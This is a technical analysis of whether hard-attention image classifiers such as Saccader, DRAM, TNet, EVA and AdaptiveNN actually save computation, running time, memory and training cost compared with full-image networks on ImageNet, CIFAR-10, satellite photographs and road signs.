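Saccader processes the whole image at full resolution before it chooses any patches. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this inefficient because taking fewer glimpses saves almost no computation. On ImageNet, they compared the computation Saccader needs with that of DRAM, their own TNet, and BagNet-77. BagNet-77 resembles Saccader's predictor but scores every patch and discards none. The times are averages per image, measured in batches of 64 on one GPU.

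| Model | Glimpses | FLOPs (billions) | Time per image (ms) | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saccader | 2 | 19.5 | 7.31 | 67.79 |
| Saccader | 30 | 19.51 | 7.36 | 72.27 |
| BagNet-77 | – | 18.42 | 5.94 | 73.42 |
| DRAM | 2 | 1.86 | 3.43 | 49.72 |
| DRAM | 8 | 5.58 | 4.61 | 67.5 |
| DRAM | 20 | 13.03 | 7.58 | 65.15 |
| TNet | 0 | 1.82 | 0.74 | 67.29 |
| TNet | 1 | 3.63 | 1.43 | 73.12 |
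| TNet | 2 | 5.43 | 2.09 | 74.12 |
| TNet | 5 | 10.84 | 3.96 | 74.62 |

Saccader uses nearly as much computation with 2 glimpses as with 30. Its selector adds about a billion operations, so Saccader uses slightly more computation than BagNet-77, and even with 30 glimpses it is about one point less accurate. TNet chooses its crops from a thumbnail. With one glimpse, its accuracy is within 0.3 points of BagNet-77's, and it uses a fifth of the operations and a quarter of the time.

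The safest comparison among these timings is between TNet and BagNet-77, because Papadopoulos and colleagues wrote both in version 2 of the software library TensorFlow. They ran Saccader and DRAM from public code for TensorFlow 1, and acknowledge that the difference may have affected the results. Times for the TensorFlow 1 code also varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 ms, compared with less than 0.1 ms for the TensorFlow 2 code.

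Memory use depends on whether a model processes its glimpses in sequence or in parallel. DRAM needs about 0.45 GB regardless of the number of glimpses, because it processes them one at a time. TNet processes its crops together, so its memory use rises from 0.57 GB with one crop to 1.47 GB with five. Saccader and BagNet-77 need about 2.5 GB or more.

Saccader's single pass over the image still takes less computation than running an ordinary network on each patch separately, an alternative that Elsayed and colleagues rejected. DRAM runs a network this way on the few patches it selects, at about 0.62 billion operations per glimpse. Doing the same for all 361 patches would take about 224 billion operations, more than eleven times Saccader's total. Processing only the six patches that Saccader selects would take less than 4 billion. Most of Saccader's computation therefore goes into detailed features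 for every candidate patch.

### Where TNet stops saving computation

TNet runs the same network once on the coarse view and once on each crop, and each run takes about 1.81 billion operations. With n glimpses, the cost in billions is

1.81 × (1 + n)

This equals BagNet-77's 18.42 billion when n is about 9.2, so TNet needs slightly less computation than BagNet-77 with nine glimpses but more with ten. In running time, the two break even at about eight glimpses, since each glimpse adds roughly 0.64 ms to the 0.74 ms for the coarse view.

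The number of pixels explains most of this. Nine glimpses and a coarse view make ten inputs of 77 by 77 pixels, or 59,290 pixels, whereas the original image has only 50,176. If N is the width of the image and P the width of a crop, processing the whole image costs about as much as (N/P)² crops. One of those goes on the coarse view, so the break-even number of glimpses is roughly

n = (N/P)² − 1

For ImageNet this gives 7.5. The actual figure is higher because BagNet-77 uses somewhat more operations per pixel on a whole image than on a crop.

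Increasing the number of glimpses from one to five triples TNet's computation and raises its accuracy by only 1.5 points, so there is little reason to use many glimpses.

### What a restricted receptive field costs

BagNet-77 uses a lot of computation for a comparison network. It is adapted from ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network that uses about 4.1 billion operations on an image of the same size and has an accuracy of 77.6%, as reported by Wang and colleagues. BagNet-77 uses about 4.5 times as much computation and is about four points less accurate, although differences in training may account for part of the accuracy gap.

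At each position, BagNet's 1 by 1 filters need a ninth of the arithmetic of the usual 3 by 3 filters. But Elsayed and colleagues also wanted closely spaced patches, so their version computes its final features on a 19 by 19 grid, which has more than seven times as many positions as ResNet-50's final 7 by 7 grid.

Suppose a layer maps 512 features to 512 features, and count a multiplication and the following addition as one operation. A 3 × 3 filter on ResNet-50's grid of 49 positions takes 512 × 512 × 9 × 49 operations, or about 116 million. A 1 × 1 filter on BagNet's grid of 361 positions takes 512 × 512 × 361, or about 95 million, so the finer grid cancels most of the reduction from the smaller filter. ResNet-50 also has many layers that already use 1 × 1 filters, and these need more operations on the finer grid. A layer that compresses 2,048 features to 512 takes 51 million operations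 on the coarse grid and 379 million on the fine one.

Hard attention saves little computation on ImageNet compared with ResNet-50. With one glimpse, TNet uses about 12% fewer operations than ResNet-50 but is 4.5 points less accurate, and with two glimpses it uses more operations. DRAM uses more computation than ResNet-50 once it takes six glimpses, which is fewer than it needs to reach its best accuracy.

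This comparison is somewhat unfair to TNet, which does not need BagNet's restriction because cropping the image already limits what a feature can depend on. Papadopoulos and colleagues used BagNet-77 inside TNet only to make the comparison with Saccader fair. At DRAM's 0.62 billion operations per crop, TNet would need about 1.2 billion for a coarse view and one glimpse, though its accuracy might also change.

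Before publication, a reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' paper asked for a comparison of "computational cost and/or parameter counts" with other networks. The reviewer found hard attention attractive partly because it might save computation. Elsayed and colleagues replied with only parameter counts, which the wording of the request allowed. Their reply gave Saccader 88.6 million parameters, nearly twice as many as DRAM, but the published paper gives it 35.6 million, fewer than DRAM.

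A convolutional network's parameter count is a poor guide to its computation because the network reuses each filter at every position. Saccader has 22% fewer parameters than DRAM but uses 3.5 times as many operations as DRAM does with eight glimpses. BagNet-77 also has a low parameter count, at 20.6 million.

### Why fewer operations can take more time

Pan and colleagues measured operations and time on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. All the glimpse models in this table except Saccader take 12 glimpses in sequence.

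| Model | FLOPs (billions) | Time per image (ms) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, full image | 0.34 | 0.89 | 78.00 |
| MobileNetV3, full image | 0.03 | 0.94 | 78.52 |
| RAM, sharp crop only | 0.01 | 2.21 | 62.27 |
| DRAM, sharp crop only | 1.74 | 1.94 | 64.81 |
| Saccader | 4.44 | 3.29 | 77.80 |
| EVA | 1.37 | 3.06 | 79.77 |
| EVA without its convolutional network | 0.07 | 3.12 | 62.41 |
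| EVA-Mobile | 0.45 | 5.59 | 76.14 |

By these counts, RAM uses about one thirty-fourth of ResNet18's operations but takes two and a half times as long. RAM has to take its glimpses one after another, so the graphics processor gets only a little work at a time.

A processor also takes time to start each operation on a block of numbers, however little arithmetic the operation contains. Suppose each start takes five microseconds. A model with 12 glimpses and 20 operations per glimpse would need 1.2 ms just to start them, while a network that processed the image once with 60 larger operations would need 0.3 ms.

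EVA's results fit this explanation. Removing its convolutional network eliminates about 95% of its operations but leaves its running time practically unchanged. EVA-Mobile uses a third of EVA's operations but takes 83% longer. EVA-Mobile's network, MobileNetV3, keeps the operation count low by dividing the work among many small layers. This adds little time when the network runs once on a full image, but EVA-Mobile repeats all those layers for every glimpse.

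DRAM uses far more arithmetic than RAM but takes slightly less time. On CIFAR-10, EVA is one or two points more accurate than the full-image networks but takes more than three times as long to run. The other glimpse models in the table are both slower and less accurate than those networks.

Hard attention can also save little computation on images this small, because the sharp crops alone, over 12 glimpses, contain three quarters as many pixels as the full photograph.

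### Comparing FLOPs across papers

The CIFAR-10 figures also show why comparing FLOPs across papers can mislead. Pan and colleagues computed theirs on a batch of nine images and, for the glimpse models, summed all 12 glimpses. Wang and colleagues report 1.82 billion operations for ResNet-18 on one 224-by-224-pixel image. A CIFAR-10 image has one forty-ninth as many pixels, so the same network should need about 0.037 billion. The 0.34 billion in the table is about nine times that, which suggests it is the total for the batch.

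The comparison between ResNet18 and RAM holds despite this problem. Even if RAM's figure were for one image and ResNet18's for nine, ResNet18 would still use about four times as many operations per image. But EVA's 1.37 billion can't safely be compared with TNet's 3.63 billion, because EVA's figure may cover nine tiny images, while TNet's covers a single larger one.

Comparisons within one set of experiments are safer. Pan and colleagues also tested models on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes. The MobileNet models below all started from weights trained on all of ImageNet.

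| Model | FLOPs (billions) | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, full image | 2.2 | 80.36 |
| Saccader-Mobile | 37.27 | 75.9 |
| EVA-Mobile | 8.87 | 71.92 |
| EVA | 6.6 | 65.86 |
| DRAM | 1.06 | 21.44 |
| RAM | 0.35 | 11.26 |

The full-image MobileNet is more accurate than EVA-Mobile and Saccader-Mobile, the two glimpse models built on it. It uses a quarter as many operations as EVA-Mobile and about a seventeenth as many as Saccader-Mobile. MobileNet is also more accurate than EVA-Mobile when both are trained from scratch (47.64% versus 42.62%), so pretraining on full images does not explain the accuracy ranking. The models that use less computation than MobileNet are far less accurate.

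Pan and colleagues compare EVA with Saccader-Mobile, which is four points more accurate but uses four times as much computation. They stress that EVA works from less visual information, and do not present it as a way to reduce MobileNet's computation. Using less visual information is a reasonable aim for studying how a model gathers evidence, but someone who only wants accurate labels with little computation would do better running MobileNet on the whole image.

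### Savings on larger images

Defenders of hard attention can argue that these images are too small to show its advantage. By the break-even formula above, a model with crops 224 pixels wide breaks even at 3 glimpses on an image 448 pixels wide, and at 15 on one 896 pixels wide. Each doubling of the image's width quadruples the computation needed to process the whole image, while the computation per glimpse stays the same.

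Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this on satellite photographs. They built TNet on EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, and compared it with EfficientNet-B0 applied to whole images. They measured time as they had on ImageNet.

| Model | Image width (pixels) | Crops | FLOPs (billions) | Time per image (ms) | Memory (GB) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 224 | – | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 62.8 |
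| EfficientNet-B0 | 448 | – | 1.54 | 3.04 | 2.6 | 69.83 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 896 | – | 6.18 | 12.18 | 10.35 | 70.6 |
| TNet | 448 | 2 | 1.16 | 2.46 | 1.55 | 71.46 |
| TNet | 448 | 3 | 1.55 | 3.18 | 2.03 | 71.57 |
| TNet | 896 | 4 | 1.94 | 4.71 | 3.13 | 72.16 |
| TNet | 896 | 6 | 2.71 | 6.13 | 3.47 | 71.92 |

On the largest images, TNet with four crops is about 2.6 times as fast as the ordinary network, uses less than a third of the memory, and is 1.6 points more accurate. At 448 pixels, TNet with three crops uses almost exactly as many operations as the ordinary network, as the formula predicts.

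However, the ordinary network at 896 pixels is a weak baseline. It takes four times as long as at 448 pixels and gains less than one point of accuracy, so a user with limited time would probably choose the smaller image. TNet with two crops still beats the ordinary network at 448 pixels, with 1.6 points more accuracy in about a fifth less time. This is good evidence that hard attention can save time in practice, but the speedup over the 448-pixel network is much smaller than 2.6 times.

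TNet also reduces running time less than it reduces operations. Going from three crops at 448 pixels to four at 896 raises its operations by 25% but its running time by 48%. The larger image adds another level of crops, which TNet cannot select until it has processed the previous level, and this probably causes part of the extra running time.

Each of these times is an average over batches of 64 images, so none of them measures how long a single image would take on its own. If TNet processed images one at a time, waiting for each level of crops might take up a larger share of the total time.

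### How the baseline changes AdaptiveNN's savings

Wang and colleagues report that AdaptiveNN reduces computation by a factor of 4 to 8 on ImageNet and six specialised image collections, and by a factor of 28 on road signs. These ratios measure FLOPs, not running time, and they depend on which ordinary network AdaptiveNN is matched against. The table's headline comparisons use ResNet-50 or DeiT-S with images 384 or 960 pixels wide. The other rows compare AdaptiveNN with networks from the same experiments that need less computation.

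| Task and ordinary network | Its FLOPs (billions) | Its accuracy (%) | AdaptiveNN's FLOPs at about that accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DeiT-S at 384 pixels | 15.52 | 81.6 | 2.86 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S at 224 pixels | 4.61 | 79.9 | 2.01 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 at 384 pixels | 12.08 | 79.1 | 3.37 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 at 224 pixels | 4.11 | 77.6 | 2.21 | 1.9 |
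| Road signs, ResNet-50 at 960 pixels | 75.88 | 90.2 | 2.7 | 28 |
| Road signs, ResNet-18 at 960 pixels | 33.50 | 89.4 | 2.7 | 12 |

Enlarging the images from 224 to 384 pixels more than triples DeiT-S's computation and adds 1.7 points of accuracy. AdaptiveNN achieves the same gain with fewer than one billion extra operations, so its advantage looks largest when compared with a network that uses much more computation to gain its last few points. Compared with the standard 224-pixel networks, AdaptiveNN uses about half as much computation. The same comparison reduces the reported savings on the six specialised collections from between 5.8 and 8.2 times to between two and three times.

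AdaptiveNN uses 28 times less computation on road signs partly because it processes far fewer pixels and partly because it is built on ResNet-18, while the ordinary network it matches is the larger ResNet-50. Compared with ResNet-18 run on whole images, it uses about 12 times less. That saving is still much larger than on ImageNet, as expected from the break-even formula for a small sign in a large scene.

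The exact amount of computation AdaptiveNN needs to match ResNet-50's accuracy is uncertain because the test set has only 648 images. At 2.74 billion operations, AdaptiveNN's accuracy ranged from 89.0% to 91.8% over five training runs. But at 3.01 billion, every run reached at least 91.1%, so the reduction in computation of about 25 times relative to that ResNet-50 does not depend on which run is chosen.

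AdaptiveNN can also improve accuracy without using more computation. Its ImageNet version with DeiT-S uses about 1.1 billion operations for the glance and the final classification, plus about 1.2 billion for each fixation. It averages 2.8 fixations, so it uses slightly less computation than the ordinary 224-pixel DeiT-S, and it is 2.2 points more accurate.

Running time may fall less than FLOPs do, because AdaptiveNN takes its fixations one after another and different images in a batch stop at different points. Unless the software regroups the remaining images, part of the processor may sit idle while the hardest ones finish. Wang and colleagues note that their method for setting the stopping thresholds could use measured latency or energy instead of FLOPs, which would suit a particular device better.

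A newer system, *FOVI* (2026), samples an image densely at the centre of gaze and sparsely towards the edges, then processes those samples with a modified network. Its models were more accurate than ordinary models limited to the same amount of computation, but less accurate than full-resolution models that used much more. The first comparison gives clearer evidence that the sampling itself helps, because simply shrinking the image would also save computation.

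### The cost of training

Training can increase or reduce the computation that hard attention requires. Elsayed and colleagues trained Saccader in three stages of 120 epochs each, an epoch being one pass through the training images. The first stage trains the BagNet that scores the patches, and the other two are needed because the model has a selector. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained TNet for 200 epochs and BagNet-77 for 175.

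Multiplying epochs by the operations per image gives a rough comparison of training computation. For each training image, Saccader needs about 6,900 billion operations, BagNet-77 about 3,200 billion, and TNet, which trains with three crops, about 1,450 billion. These totals exclude backpropagation and assume that TNet samples one set of crops per image in each epoch. On this estimate, Saccader's selector roughly doubles the computation needed to train BagNet-77, while TNet's smaller inputs reduce it by more than half.

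TNet's advantage is greater on large images. For the satellite photographs, it trained for 40 epochs on images 448 pixels wide, then for 10 epochs on images 896 pixels wide. By the same rough count, an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 would use as much computation in about 11 epochs at the larger size as TNet used in all 50.

AdaptiveNN cannot save computation during training by stopping early, because its training loss covers every step up to the maximum number of fixations. With four fixations, its DeiT-S version uses about 6 billion operations per image. Training also runs the fixation network on a shrunken copy of the whole image, which brings the total to roughly 7 billion, compared with 4.6 billion for an ordinary DeiT-S at 224 pixels. Both models train for 300 epochs.

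A user can adjust a single AdaptiveNN model to use anywhere from 1.2 to about 5.3 billion operations per image by changing its thresholds. To cover a similar range with ordinary networks, Wang and colleagues had to vary the network size and image resolution, which usually means training a separate model for each setting.

### Paying for an explanation only when someone wants one

The natural alternative to a classifier with built-in glimpses is an ordinary classifier plus a heatmap, so a fair comparison has to include the operations needed to produce the heatmap. A gradient-based heatmap requires a backward pass, which takes roughly as many operations as a forward pass because it goes through the same layers in reverse. ResNet-50 with such a heatmap would therefore use about 8.2 billion operations, less than half of Saccader's 19.5 billion. A class activation map would add almost no operations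 to the forward pass.

Making a heatmap by covering 100 patches in turn would take about 410 billion additional operations with ResNet-50, 21 times as many as Saccader uses.

But a user can compute a heatmap only for the predictions that someone wants to inspect, whereas Saccader does its extra computation on every image. It uses about 15.4 billion more operations per image than ResNet-50, or about 3.8% of the 410 billion needed for one of these computationally heavy heatmaps. Saccader therefore uses less computation overall only if people want such a heatmap for more than about 4% of predictions. For heatmaps that need a single backward pass, ResNet-50 uses less computation even if people inspect every prediction. Saccader's extra computation does provide a guarantee that neither kind of heatmap offers, since its predictor receives nothing from outside the displayed patches.

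With large images, the comparison reverses. On satellite photographs 896 pixels wide, EfficientNet-B0 uses 6.18 billion operations per image without a heatmap, and the backward pass to produce one would bring the total to about 12.4 billion. TNet uses 1.94 billion operations to classify each photograph and record its four crops.
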